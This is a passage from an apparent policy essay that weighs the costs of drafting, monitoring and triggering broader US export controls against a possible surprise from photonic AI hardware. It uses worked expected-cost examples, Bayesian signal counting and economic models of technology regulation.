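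The assumption is more convincing for expertise than for legal powers, since BIS can already issue rules and letters within days. *Radical Optionality* reports that private companies can pay AI specialists orders of magnitude more than governments do, and that US government hiring is slow. It suggests a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. For hardware controls, this reserve might include engineers who know how to test photonic and analogue chips.

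Winter and Bullock consider their measures nearly free for AI companies, so the main cost is public money. They think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital, because even a 5% chance of a useful result would justify the expense many times over.

The hardware example also has a 5% probability, but preparing is worth at most 6, or 60 if every loss after a surprise were ten times larger, so it does not support unlimited spending. Winter and Bullock's conclusion therefore depends on the enormous stakes in their first assumption, and someone who rejects that assumption should set a budget.

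### How preparation could cost more than it saves

Preparing has an expected cost of 6 in the example, 4 less than waiting. That advantage could disappear if having a draft changed how officials or companies behaved, or if the draft proved useless.

Officials with a rule ready might bring it into force without good reason. Winter and Bullock compare this to giving regulators a hammer and having them imagine nails. In the example, suppose that a prepared regulator has a probability *q* of broadening the controls too soon, whether or not a surprise is coming. The expected cost of preparing is then:

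2 + (1 − *q*) × 0.05 × 80 + *q* × 20.5 = 6 + 16.5*q*

Preparing is better than waiting as long as *q* is below about 24%. This assumes that an unprepared regulator would never broaden controls too soon. If it might, only the increase in that risk counts against preparing.

The letter to Anthropic shows why people worry about such powers. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and State Department, treated the controls as unprecedented. According to Hsiao, the episode also prompted a push in other countries for AI that does not depend on the United States. Bullock (2026), in a short restatement of the essay that he published less than a week after the restrictions ended, accepted that he could not promise that governments would never abuse new powers.

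Winter and Bullock mainly reply that elected officials should oversee the agencies, and that weakening regulators is a poor way to prevent overregulation. They also chose not to recommend wider emergency powers, because these could be abused. Preparing a hardware rule, by contrast, includes securing the legal power to act. In the United States, though, BIS already has most of that power and would keep it even if it were prevented from writing a draft. A draft with a narrow definition might even restrain officials who would otherwise have to improvise.

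Companies and foreign governments may also react to the draft. If BIS published it, rivals could buy tools before it took effect, and manufacturers could design products just below the threshold, as Nvidia did with the A800. Preparing has the lower expected cost until the loss after a surprise exceeds 160, so stockpiling would have to be severe to make waiting the better choice. The expense to domestic companies that postpone investment is harder to limit.

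A secret draft would avoid some of these reactions, but nobody outside the government could point out its mistakes. *Radical Optionality* acknowledges a similar tradeoff, since skipping public comment makes an agency faster but gives the public less say. As a compromise, the government could publish its method for measuring photonic performance and ask for comments, while keeping the threshold and the list of affected tools confidential. Engineers could then test the most technical part of the rule without buyers learning exactly what to stockpile.

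Drafts can also go out of date. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 US law on home audio recording that personal computers made largely obsolete almost as soon as it passed. A hardware draft would need regular reviews, which the example does not include. If each yearly review cost 0.5, eight of them would add 4 and use up the whole advantage over waiting.

A draft is useful only if the government is willing to bring it into force, and even mild preparation can lose political support. Under President Biden, BIS proposed that companies building the most advanced AI systems report to it on their safety tests and security. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months, and the AI companies did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Preparation cannot prevent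 a loss of political support, but it can make action easier by leaving ministers fewer decisions to make in a crisis.

The risks of an outdated draft and an unwilling government are worse in combination. Let *u* be the chance that, after a surprise, the draft fits the new hardware and the government uses it. If either fails, suppose that the loss is the full 200. The expected cost of preparing is then:

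2 + 0.05 × [80*u* + 200(1 − *u*)] = 12 − 6*u*

Preparing has a lower expected cost than waiting only if *u* is above one third. A draft with a 60% chance of fitting the hardware and a 50% chance of being used would fail this test, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Its expected cost would be 10.2, slightly more than for waiting. With only one of these risks, preparing would still be the better choice.

### Mechanisms that need research first

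Some controls would depend on features built into the hardware. Governments cannot use export rules to see who is using a chip after its sale, so researchers have proposed chips that help verify their own location or stop working unless the owner renews a digital licence. A government could draft a requirement for such a feature in a few weeks, but companies could not comply until engineers had made the feature work.

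The feature would have to withstand an owner who can open the chip, disconnect it or send it false signals. Engineers would need to design it, other teams to try to break it, and manufacturers then to add it to new products, which could take years. Most chips already sold would still lack it.

Alternative hardware makes the task harder. The security feature would probably use digital electronics, while the valuable calculations might be done with light, so an owner might be able to keep the optical part and replace the electronics. Governments could fund research into whether engineers can tie the two parts together securely, and doing so would not restrict anyone's trade.

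Starting early saves only the time that passes before the surprise. If the work takes five years and a surprise comes in two, a government that starts today will wait three years after the surprise for a working mechanism, rather than the five it would wait if it started then. The mechanism would be useful mainly for hardware made by US or allied companies, since a Chinese manufacturer outside the reach of the controls would have no reason to include it.

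## Monitoring mandates and triggers for action

A drafted rule has no effect until a regulator decides to use it, and that decision may come a year or two late if a rival conceals its progress. A government can shorten the delay by requiring companies to report certain hardware developments and by setting triggers, which are conditions fixed in advance that lead to a specific action when a report shows they have been met. It is hard to choose triggers that appear early enough to be useful but do not produce too many false alarms.

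### Plans with the next step built in

Water managers have long experience with this problem, because dikes last for generations and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) set out a widely used method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. It works roughly as follows, with invented figures for a dike:

1. Planners work out when each policy would stop meeting its goal. The present dike might be high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres.
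2. They estimate when that could happen. At 5 millimetres a year it would take 100 years, and at 10 millimetres it would take 50.
3. They list the policies that could take over and draw the possible sequences as a map, rather like a metro map with stations where passengers can change lines.
4. They begin the first policy, along with cheap steps that keep later ones possible, such as reserving land for a wider dike.
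5. They choose signposts, which are the things to monitor, and set a trigger for each.

The trigger must come early enough to put the new policy in place before the old one fails. If a dike can handle 50 centimetres of sea level rise, a higher one takes 20 years to build, and the sea is rising by 10 millimetres a year, work must start by the time the rise reaches 30 centimetres.

The building time for hardware controls is the time it takes to draft them, write technical definitions and talk with allies. A government that has already done this work can wait longer before acting, and will then have better evidence.

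The Dutch Delta Programme, the national plan against floods and water shortages, has used this approach in practice. In 2008 a government committee recommended raising the level of the IJsselmeer, the country's largest lake, by up to 1.5 metres so that its water could still drain into a higher sea. The 2014 plan instead kept the average winter level unchanged until 2050, relied on pumps to remove the extra water, and left open the option of a much smaller rise after 2050. This avoided a costly commitment that the country might never need.

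The programme reviews its main decisions every six years, and experts look for warning signs in between. In 2018 the research institute Deltares reported that melting in Antarctica could make the sea rise much faster after 2050 than the plan had assumed. The government responded in 2019 with a research programme on sea-level rise rather than immediately ordering new defences, which would have cost much more.

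Even in this case some signposts work badly. Extreme river floods are so rare that it can take decades of records to see a trend. But nobody can hide the level of the sea, and it changes slowly. A hardware regulator has to watch for developments that may be concealed or sudden.

### Signals from weak to strong

The table lists five signals of a hardware surprise, starting with the weakest:

| Signal | What it would establish | Who could have to report it |
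|---|---|---|
| Laboratory claim | An effect works on a small scale | Universities and companies with public research grants |
| Independent benchmark on a full AI workload | A complete machine runs a real model at a competitive speed and cost | Test laboratories, and makers bidding for public contracts |
| Software support | Developers can move ordinary models to the hardware without rewriting them | Hardware makers and companies that maintain AI software |
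| Volume production | A factory makes large numbers of working chips | Chip factories, toolmakers and suppliers of parts |
| Purchases by major AI developers | Buyers with a choice pay for the new hardware | AI developers and data-centre operators |

Laboratory claims are weak evidence because photonic machines can lose their advantages as they grow. Lightelligence, a Shanghai company that makes photonic processors, quotes a scientific reviewer as saying that researchers in the field often infer the performance of large systems from small demonstrations. According to SJTU OPTICompt Lab, a research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one reason the advantages can shrink is that complex tasks need programmable and non-linear operations, which are hard to do with light alone. Designers can add electronics for these operations, but converting signals between light and electricity takes time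 and power.

Several such claims have come from China. All About Industries, a trade publication, describes a chip called Meteor-1 with a peak performance of 2,560 trillion operations a second, which its developers compare to Nvidia's most advanced processors. Another chip, Taichi II, is reportedly about a thousand times more energy-efficient than Nvidia's H100, though the publication calls this difficult to verify. A regulator can't determine from peak figures like these how fast a complete system would run a whole AI model.

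A benchmark could answer that question, and photonics researchers have begun to propose what it should measure. Wang (2026), in *光计算落地不再“凭感觉”，我国科研团队给出实用化量化标尺*, reports that a team from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities published thresholds for practical optical computing in September. The thresholds cover computing power, bandwidth, energy efficiency, density and precision, with different levels for data-centre servers, consumer processors and small devices. For large AI models, the team thinks a system must scale to a billion parameters. Leading models are much larger, so a machine could meet this threshold without being a hardware surprise, though one that failed would be no immediate threat.

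Software is a separate obstacle. Photonic computing has no common set of programming tools, according to Zhidongxi's *光计算来到商业化拐点，中国企业开始创造自己的“硬件彩票”* (2026). Customers do not want to rewrite their algorithms for unproven hardware, and suppliers can't bring down the cost of optical parts without more customers. Ordinary AI software running well on photonic machines would be a significant change, and an easy one to monitor, because a company that wants outside developers to use its tools has to publish them.

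The last two signals to appear are the strongest because they cost the most to fake. But by the time major developers are placing large orders, a rival may already have most of the tools and skills it needs.

A reporting mandate also covers only companies within the government's reach, so a Chinese laboratory has no duty to report to Washington. Information from foreign suppliers may have to fill the gap. All About Industries reports that Chinese companies supply only about 4% of their home market for particularly fast laser chips, so a large expansion of photonic computing might show up in foreign laser makers' orders. It puts China's share of world capacity in thin-film lithium niobate, another important photonic material, at about 42%, so foreign orders would reveal much less there. Share listings can help too. Lightelligence listed in Hong Kong in April 2026, so it has to publish accounts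 that may show whether anyone is buying its processors.

### Shanghai's photonic laboratory

The Shanghai laboratory for photonic computing opened on 10 June 2026. It is a joint project of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lightelligence (Stan, 2026, *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs*). Jiang lists the laboratory's research topics as chip architecture, optical components, the integration of photonics with silicon, and the algorithms and commercial uses that would make the chips viable.

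The opening showed that a university and a company were willing to put resources into the field, but it did not demonstrate a new machine. The laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, admitted that photonics lacks the mature software and algorithms needed to make full use of the hardware. China has treated photonics as a national priority since 2015, so it would probably have opened laboratories like this whether or not a breakthrough was near. *上海启动神经形态光计算与边缘智能重点实验室* (Yu, 2026) reports that another laboratory opened in Shanghai in September to work on light-based neuromorphic computing for settings such as factories and transport.

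Lightelligence's products are more informative than laboratory results. The company claims to be the first to deploy hybrid optical-electronic computing on a large scale. But Zhidongxi describes the technology's first everyday use as a door-access system in Lightelligence's own offices, which performs a few hundred image-recognition tasks a day.

Its newest processor, PACE 3, came back from the factory in June and is meant to run large language models with little delay. It multiplies by a grid of numbers larger than 256 × 256. A 256 × 256 grid holds 65,536 numbers, so a model with a billion parameters would fill it about 15,000 times. The processor could still be useful if it can reload the grid quickly and accurately enough. Testing it on a full model would show whether it can.

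Lightelligence's founder expects silicon photonic chips to make up more than 30% of the chips in computing centres within five years, up from under 3% in 2026. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai takes the lead* (2026) reports this forecast, along with the company's part in a new cluster of 10,000 graphics processors. The founder has a financial interest in promoting the company's shares. The forecast may also be weak evidence of a hardware surprise, since photonic chips can carry data between conventional processors as well as compute. The new cluster still depends on the factories that make its graphics processors.

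### Prinano's nanoimprint claim

On 5 June 2026 the Hangzhou company Prinano announced that it had validated mass production of photonic chips on 8-inch wafers without deep ultraviolet lithography, at about a tenth of the usual cost. It worked with Shenzhen Litra Technology, a photonic chip maker. The process, nanoimprint lithography, presses a patterned template into a soft layer on the wafer, so it needs none of the complex optics in ASML's machines.

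Some evidence suggests that Prinano's machine is a real product. Huxiu's *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备 单片成本仅为DUV十分之一* (2026) reports that a paying customer received a machine on the day of the announcement and planned to use it in place of an imported one. But Kuai Keji's *完全绕开ASML深紫外光刻路线！国产真空气压式晶圆级纳米压印光刻机成本降至DUV 1/10* (2026) reports that Prinano did not disclose its yield (the share of chips that work), its shipments or orders, or any independent validation. Without the yield, nobody can check the claimed saving, because a process that ruins most of its chips can cost more per working chip even if each wafer is cheap.

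The templates also wear out through contact with the wafer, and Huxiu reports that manufacturers cannot yet predict how long one will last. Nanoimprinting suits chips with few patterned layers, usually under ten, whereas advanced logic chips have dozens, and each must align closely with the one below. Prinano reports alignment precision better than 100 nanometres, according to TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Claims 8-inch Photonic Chip Mass Production Using Nanoimprint Tech* (2026). Huxiu reports 1.8 nanometres for a nanoimprint machine from Japan's Canon.

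The research firm SemiAnalysis called Prinano "much less mature" than Canon. It also found that even Canon's method would not compete with EUV in the foreseeable future (van Gerven, 2025, *Nanoimprint lithography won't compete with EUV anytime soon*).

TrendForce adds that Prinano has no plans to compete in AI chips. Its target markets are optical communications, sensors and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The claim is therefore poor evidence that competitive AI hardware is coming, but it matters more for how well wider controls would work. If Chinese companies can make their own tools for photonic chips, restricting foreign tools will protect less, so the cost of a surprise after broadening the controls could be well above the 30 in the worked example.

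### How far a signal should move the estimate

In the example, the probability of a surprise starts at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose that a certain signal is twice as likely to appear if a surprise is coming as if none is. By Bayes' rule, the regulator multiplies the odds by two for each such signal, provided the signals are independent:

| Independent signals | Odds of a surprise | Probability |
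|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5.0% |
| One | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| Two | 4 to 19 | 17.4% |
| Three | 8 to 19 | 29.6% |

Three modest signals are enough to pass 25.7%, the probability above which broadening has a lower expected cost than preparing. If the regulator has already drafted the rule, it cannot recover the 2 it spent, so the trigger for using the draft is slightly higher:

20 + 10*p* < 80*p*, so *p* > 20/70, or 28.6%

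Three independent signals pass this test as well, but only just.

News reports are rarely independent of one another. Coverage of Prinano, for example, began with the company's own post on WeChat. *Chinese start-up claims nanoimprint tech can mass-produce optical chips without ASML gear* (Liu) reported the post and noted the debate over volumes and yields. *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* (Uko, 2026) covered the claim on 8 June, and TrendForce cited both outlets two days later. The Korean site Digital Today relied on the Japanese site Gigazine, which had reported the same announcement.

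A regulator that counted three of these articles as separate signals would estimate the probability at 29.6% and broaden the controls. Since they all repeat one claim, the estimate should be 9.5% at most. If later articles add a little evidence, perhaps because their writers checked something, the regulator could multiply the odds by 1.1 instead of 2 for each article after the first. Three articles would then bring the probability to 11.3%.

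Repetition can also introduce mistakes. Jiang reported that the Shanghai laboratory opened on Wednesday 10 June and that a local newspaper covered it on Thursday. Stan's article, which links to Jiang's, gives Thursday as the opening day. This error is harmless, but a similar one about a chip's performance could do harm.

The absence of an expected signal is also evidence. Suppose that the signal appears in 60% of cases when a surprise is coming and in 30% when none is. If it does not appear, the odds of a surprise are multiplied by 0.4/0.7, and the probability drops from 5% to 2.9%. An agency that records every exciting announcement but never records missing benchmarks will gradually overestimate the probability of a surprise and end up acting on that error.

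The two June cases should probably change the estimate very little. If each is 1.3 times as likely when a surprise is coming as when one is not, and the two are independent, they raise the probability of a surprise from 5% to 8.2%. The 1.3 is a judgement, but the ratio for each case would have to be about 2.8 to reach the 28.6% trigger, which seems far too high for the opening of a laboratory and a company's claim about chips for other markets.

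### Monitoring combined with a draft

Both monitoring and drafting can reduce the loss from a surprise, but they partly duplicate each other. Take the original warning system, with 80% detection and 10% false alarms, and leave out its running cost. A regulator with a draft pays 2 at the start, broadens after an alarm, and otherwise keeps the draft in reserve. Its expected cost is:

2 + 0.04 × 30 + 0.095 × 20 + 0.01 × 80 = 5.9

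The result depends on whether the warning lasts longer than rulemaking. If it does, a regulator without a draft can write the rule after the alarm and still be in time. If it doesn't, suppose that the delay raises the cost of a surprise after an alarm from 30 to 130 for a regulator with no draft:

| Policy | Expected cost if the warning lasts longer | Expected cost if rulemaking takes longer |
|---|---|---|
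| Neither | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Draft only | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Monitor only | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Monitoring alone has the lowest cost if the warning is long, and adding a draft raises that cost by 0.8. If the warning is short, monitoring alone is barely better than doing nothing, and adding a draft lowers the cost by 3.2. A regulator would not know in advance which warning it would get, and monitoring alone has a lower expected cost than monitoring with a draft only if the chance of a short warning is below 20%. The chance is probably well above that, because changing chip thresholds took BIS about a year and CSIS expects China to conceal breakthroughs for one or two years.

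The table gives a less encouraging result for monitoring. Once the regulator has a draft, this warning system reduces the expected cost only from 6.0 to 5.9, so even a small monitoring office might cost more than it saved. Acting on true alarms saves 0.04 × (80 − 30) = 2.0, but acting on false ones costs 0.095 × 20 = 1.9.

If the false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 2%, the loss from false alarms would be only 0.38, and monitoring would be worth 1.6. Perfect detection with the original false-alarm rate would raise the value of monitoring only to 0.6. A government that has already drafted its rule should therefore spend most of its monitoring budget on checking alarms, for example by buying photonic machines and testing them on full AI models, rather than on collecting more announcements.

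### Automatic and advisory triggers

An automatic trigger brings the rule into force as soon as a condition is met. An advisory trigger requires officials to review the evidence and decide, preferably by a deadline. The Dutch response to the Antarctic findings was closer to an advisory trigger.

Automatic triggers are fast, and they make it harder for companies to lobby against a control at the last minute. They also suit governments that expect to hesitate when the time comes to act. However, someone has to write the condition before anyone knows what the new hardware will look like. The condition must also be observable, which rules out "a 30% probability of a surprise". A usable condition might be that an independent laboratory has run a large language model on hardware from older factories at no more than twice the cost on current graphics processors. That wording would miss a machine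 that was good only at training, and a rival could avoid triggering it by never submitting its machine for testing.

An advisory trigger lets officials notice such problems but delays action. With a rule already drafted, a review that cut false alarms from 10% to 2% would save 1.52. Each extra unit of damage from delay offsets 0.04 of that saving, so the review is worthwhile if delay adds less than 38 to the damage from a real surprise. The same calculation applies to a regulator that waits for a stronger signal, such as volume production, instead of acting on laboratory reports. It assumes that officials approve every true alarm. If they rejected half of them, the review would save only 0.52 and would be worthwhile only if delay added less than about 26 to the damage.

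An advisory trigger with a default falls between these two designs. The rule takes effect after, say, 60 days unless a named official stops it and publishes the reasons. The UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme had a similar clause, under which old sanctions would return 30 days after a formal complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. They returned in September 2025. This kind of default leaves time to catch a false alarm but makes somebody responsible for inaction.

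Different signals can also set off different actions:

- A credible laboratory claim leads the government to buy or build a test machine.
- A good result on a full AI workload leads it to update the draft and begin final talks with allies.
- Volume production or large purchases start the 60-day period.

The first two steps are cheap and easy to reverse, so they could be automatic. The last step should require a review because it is the only one that restricts trade.

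### Why lifting needs a lower trigger

If controls were imposed and lifted at the same probability threshold, small changes in the evidence could switch them on and off repeatedly. Each switch would be costly because part of a control's burden is a sunk cost.

Suppose that half of the 20 is lost as soon as the rule takes effect, and that lifting the rule would save the other half. A regulator deciding whether to keep the control should ignore the 10 it has already lost. Keeping the control costs a further 10, plus 10 if a surprise comes. Lifting it and going back to the draft costs nothing more unless a surprise comes, but then the loss is 80. Keeping the control is therefore better when:

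10 + 10*p* < 80*p*, so *p* > 10/70, or 14.3%

The regulator should impose the control when the probability is above 28.6% and lift it when the probability is below 14.3%. Suppose three independent signals raise the probability to 29.6%, and the regulator imposes the control. If one signal proves false, the probability falls to 17.4%, and the control should stay. If a second also proves false, the probability falls to 9.5%, and the regulator should lift the control.

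The gap grows with the unrecoverable share of the burden. Both triggers would be 28.6% if the whole burden were recoverable, but the lifting trigger would be 2.9% if 90% of it were unrecoverable. Uncertainty about the future widens the gap further, as Dixit showed in 1989 for companies deciding whether to enter or leave a market. They hold back from both moves because conditions may soon change again.

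A low probability threshold for lifting a control makes it easy for the control to outlive its purpose, especially if the officials who run it also estimate the probability. A fixed end date, like a repeal clause, would help. Officials could then renew the control only if an outside panel found that the evidence still supported a probability above 14.3%. The panel should look at new benchmark results and production data, because reusing the announcements that led to the control would count the same evidence twice.

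## When controls change what is learned and how others act

Most of the calculations so far assume that policy affects neither the 5% chance of a hardware surprise nor the rate at which evidence about new hardware arrives. Both assumptions are doubtful. A control can cut off research that would have shown whether photonic chips work, give a rival a reason to develop them, or prompt buyers to stock up before it takes effect.

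### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have studied how policy affects learning in models of how fast society should adopt a risky technology such as AI. Their recommendations differ largely because they assume the evidence comes from different sources.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy that can switch each of its sectors from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. Call the probability that it is dangerous *µ*. If it is, the disaster arrives at a constant yearly rate *λ*, so each quiet year makes the technology look safer:

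d*µ*/d*t* = −*λµ*(1 − *µ*)

The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. In a numerical illustration, *µ* starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years, by which time *µ* has fallen to about 3%. If it improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower for a better technology here because its potential for damage grows with its abilities.

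Delay is valuable in this model because evidence arrives at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mostly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that in practice early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people learn about harm by using the technology. In its model, a planner who weighs everyone's costs and benefits chooses how much to adopt in each of two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share adopted, so it is zero if nobody uses the technology.

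The next table applies this set-up to invented numbers. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The planner gives the second period 90% of the weight of the first. The entries are the best levels of adoption in the first period:

| How the planner learns | 20% chance of harm, reversible | 20%, irreversible | 27%, reversible | 27%, irreversible |
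|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| From use | 100% | 69% | 100% | 45% |
| From a laboratory that detects half of all harms | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without learning, the planner adopts the technology fully if the chance of harm is below 25% and otherwise not at all. When planners can learn from use and adoption is reversible, even the pessimist adopts fully, because the first period works as an experiment. If adoption is irreversible, the optimist and the pessimist both try the technology on a limited scale. With laboratory learning, Gans's term for the kind Acemoglu and Lensman assume, the optimist waits for the results before adopting irreversibly.

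### When the company knows more than the regulator

In both models, the planner sees all the evidence. A company developing a technology usually knows more than its regulator and often has more to gain from continuing.

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule with the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, or how. One such rule charges a fixed fee and sets a hard quota on development. The company pays no further tax below the quota, so it stops when its own evidence is bad enough, and by then the regulator would want it to stop too.

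The quota guards against "weak optimism", in which a long period without an accident may encourage the company to continue when the regulator, with the same evidence, would stop. The worst-case losses from this have no limit under a tax that merely rises with the amount of development. If the regulator is also learning, it should adjust the quota, but only when its own beliefs change.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. Its rule, an adaptive speed limit, caps how far the company can take an irreversible technology in each period. The regulator bases the cap on how fast it would go if it ran the project itself with only its own information, and updates the cap as evidence arrives.

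They prove that no other rule can guarantee the regulator a better result than the speed limit. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator could do no better than run the project itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The rest of the proof shows that the speed limit always achieves at least this much.

If the company goes as fast as the cap allows, it does what the regulator would have done. A company that goes more slowly, perhaps because of evidence that only it has, is the harder case. For this case, the proof relies on the assumption that the company is keener than society to go fast, because it receives a larger share of the benefits than of the harms.

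Suppose that slowing down gives up a benefit of 10 if the technology is safe and avoids harm of 30 if it is dangerous. The company gets all of the benefit but bears only half of the harm. It slows down only if it puts the chance of danger above 40%, the point at which its expected harm (0.4 × 15) equals its expected benefit (0.6 × 10). Society would prefer to slow down above 25%, so whenever the company slows down, society can expect to gain too.

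More generally, let *g* be the function that converts society's payoff into the company's, and *g′*(0) its slope for very small gains. Then:

society's expected gain from going slower ≥ the company's expected gain ÷ *g′*(0)

A company that chooses to go slower expects to gain, or at least not to lose, so society can expect the same. The proof works backwards from the last period to extend this result to the whole path of development, including the value of being able to stop later.

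Their other main result concerns whether the regulator will keep to its rule. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where a replacement would do at least as well in every case and better in some. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee.

Any other rule with the same guarantee must have the same caps and let the company reach them without a net charge, so it can differ only in its payments below the caps. If those payments reward the company for going further, the regulator will later want to remove the reward, because without it the company would stop earlier in some cases where society wants it to. A company that foresaw this would have no reason to trust the original rule.

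### What carries over to hardware controls

All four models concern the adoption of a technology. A hardware regulator isn't deciding how much photonic computing society should use, and the developers it worries about most may be in China, beyond its reach. Some of the reasoning still applies:

| Model | Assumption about learning | Recommendation | Closest counterpart in hardware controls |
|---|---|---|---|
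| Acemoglu and Lensman | Evidence comes with time | Adopt slowly, then faster | Wait for research that continues whatever the regulator does |
| Gans | Evidence comes from use | Adopt faster if it can be undone | Try a narrow control to see what it costs |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024 | The company learns privately | Set a hard quota that follows the regulator's beliefs | Cap total exports of certain tools |
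| Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026 | Evidence comes from both time and use, and the company may know more | Cap progress in each period | Cap exports of those tools each year |

The case for waiting is strongest if photonics research continues regardless of the controls. A broad control could reduce the available evidence by stopping joint projects or discouraging companies from building the machines that a regulator would want to test. The regulator would then bear the control's downsides and know less about whether it was necessary.

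A control can also be an experiment that shows how burdensome broader controls would be. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the burden of broadening is 2, and otherwise it is 26, which keeps the average at 20. At a 5% chance of a surprise, the expected loss from broadening would be 2.5 if the burden were 2, compared with 6 from preparing. A pilot on a few tools that revealed the burden would be worth up to 0.25 × 3.5, or about 0.9. The pilot's own burden must be small, since customers who leave during it may not come back.

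The speed limit fits exports of chipmaking tools fairly well because deliveries are hard to undo, and the exporter earns the revenue while the public bears most of the security risk. The January 2026 rule already limited the quantity of some chip shipments to China by tying them to the volume of US sales.

However, the proof does not apply to a rival government. In the model, the company and society both benefit from a safe technology and both suffer from a dangerous one, though to different degrees. But a rival's success may itself be the harm the regulator fears. A rival that appears to slow down may also be continuing the work in secret.

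### Whether chip controls make a surprise more likely

CSIS expects China to invest where US controls are weak or absent. Its examples include neuromorphic computing, graphene and other very thin materials that might replace silicon. It points out that China came to lead in electric vehicles without mastering the combustion engine, and that Huawei succeeded in telecommunications by focusing on internet calls instead of traditional telephone switching.

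This is an expert's judgement about incentives, and it doesn't measure how much the controls have changed Chinese research. China's push into photonics, for example, began seven years before the main chip controls.

The controls could also push Chinese money in other directions. CSIS reports that Huawei is trying to remove American components from its supply chain and allegedly has a prototype EUV machine. Money spent on copying EUV machines does little to advance photonic computing. CSIS also expects China to look for algorithms that need much less computing power, which wider hardware controls would not cover.

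Suppose that the existing controls on leading-edge fabs do raise the chance of a hardware surprise from 5% to 8%. The expected costs become:

| Option | Cost at 5% | Cost at 8% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broaden now | 20.5 | 20.8 | 0.3 |
| Wait | 10.0 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| Prepare | 6.0 | 8.4 | 2.4 |

Preparing is still the best option. The increase is a hidden drawback of the fab controls, which a government should weigh against whatever they achieve. The increase is 6 for a government that plans to wait but only 2.4 for one that prepares, so preparing also makes the existing chip controls less risky.

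The cost of broadening barely changes in the table because the example assumes that wider controls limit the damage from a surprise to 10. This is hard to believe if the controls themselves provoked the surprise, because a rival that developed new hardware to escape foreign suppliers would probably make its own tools too. If the damage after broadening were 80 and the probability 8%, broadening would cost 26.4. Making a surprise less likely would not improve the case for broadening much, because it would still cost 20 if the probability fell to zero.

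A published draft might also encourage a rival to look for alternatives. If waiting would leave the probability at 5%, preparing is cheaper as long as the draft does not raise it above 10%.

### Triggers that buyers can see coming

A public trigger tells buyers what to stockpile. It also gives a rival a head start, because the rival knows about its own progress before the regulator does. If stockpiling raised the loss after a surprise from 80 to 120 for a prepared regulator, the expected cost of preparing would be:

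2 + 0.05 × 120 = 8.0

This is still less than the 10 for waiting, because the loss remains below the break-even level of 160.

Rivals can also manipulate the evidence. CSIS suggests that China may keep American attention on visible but less important measures while it advances along other paths, and that China's published target for national computing capacity may be a feint. A rival could also exaggerate its progress to provoke controls that burden the United States and its allies without benefiting them. An automatic trigger is especially vulnerable because officials cannot first consider who benefits from the rival's announcement.

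A secret trigger would make stockpiling harder, but without outside scrutiny it might also reduce *u*, the chance that the draft fits the new hardware and the government uses it. If the loss is again 200 when either fails, the expected costs are:

- Public trigger: 2 + 0.05 × [120*u* + 200(1 − *u*)] = 12 − 4*u*
- Secret trigger: 2 + 0.05 × [80*u* + 200(1 − *u*)] = 12 − 6*u*

Secrecy is therefore worthwhile if it reduces *u* by less than a third. For example, if a public draft were certain to work, a secret one would need at least a two-thirds chance of working.

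A trigger is hard to keep secret when the control depends on several allied governments. A leak might help only the best-connected buyers, who could stockpile before anyone else noticed. Ministers could also ignore a secret trigger without explaining themselves, which removes much of the reason to set one in advance.

A retroactive trigger would discourage stockpiling by reducing the value of goods bought after the announcement. The US Constitution forbids laws that punish people for acts that were legal at the time, so the government could not prosecute companies for sales made before the trigger was met. But it could announce that, once the trigger is met, companies will need a licence to repair or update any machine delivered since the announcement.

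If the retroactive clause made half of the extra stockpile useless, the loss after a surprise would fall from 120 to 100 and the cost of preparing from 8.0 to 7.0. However, ordinary buyers would also worry about losing support for their machines. If that worry added more than 1 to the burden on trade, the clause would not be worthwhile. The clause would also have little effect on chips, which need few repairs, or on older tools, where the existing ban on US support also has little effect.

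The regulator could instead limit stockpiling directly with a yearly cap on shipments. A cap slightly above normal sales would not affect most customers. If it cut the extra loss from 40 to 10, a public trigger would cost 6.5, so the cap would be worthwhile if its own burden was below 1.5. If other toolmaking countries did not adopt the cap, it would merely shift sales to them.

Stockpiling is also evidence. If a sudden increase in orders for photonic tools were three times as likely when a surprise was coming, seeing one would raise the probability of a surprise from 5% to 13.6%. But customers may be ordering only because they fear the rule, as Nvidia's Chinese customers did when they rushed to buy the H20. The more publicity a trigger receives, the weaker such orders are as evidence about the technology.

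### When fear of a rival removes the value of waiting

The earlier real-options calculation represented a rival only as a fixed yearly chance that acting would stop being useful. In an option game, the rival also chooses when to act, and each side's best timing depends on what it expects the other to do.

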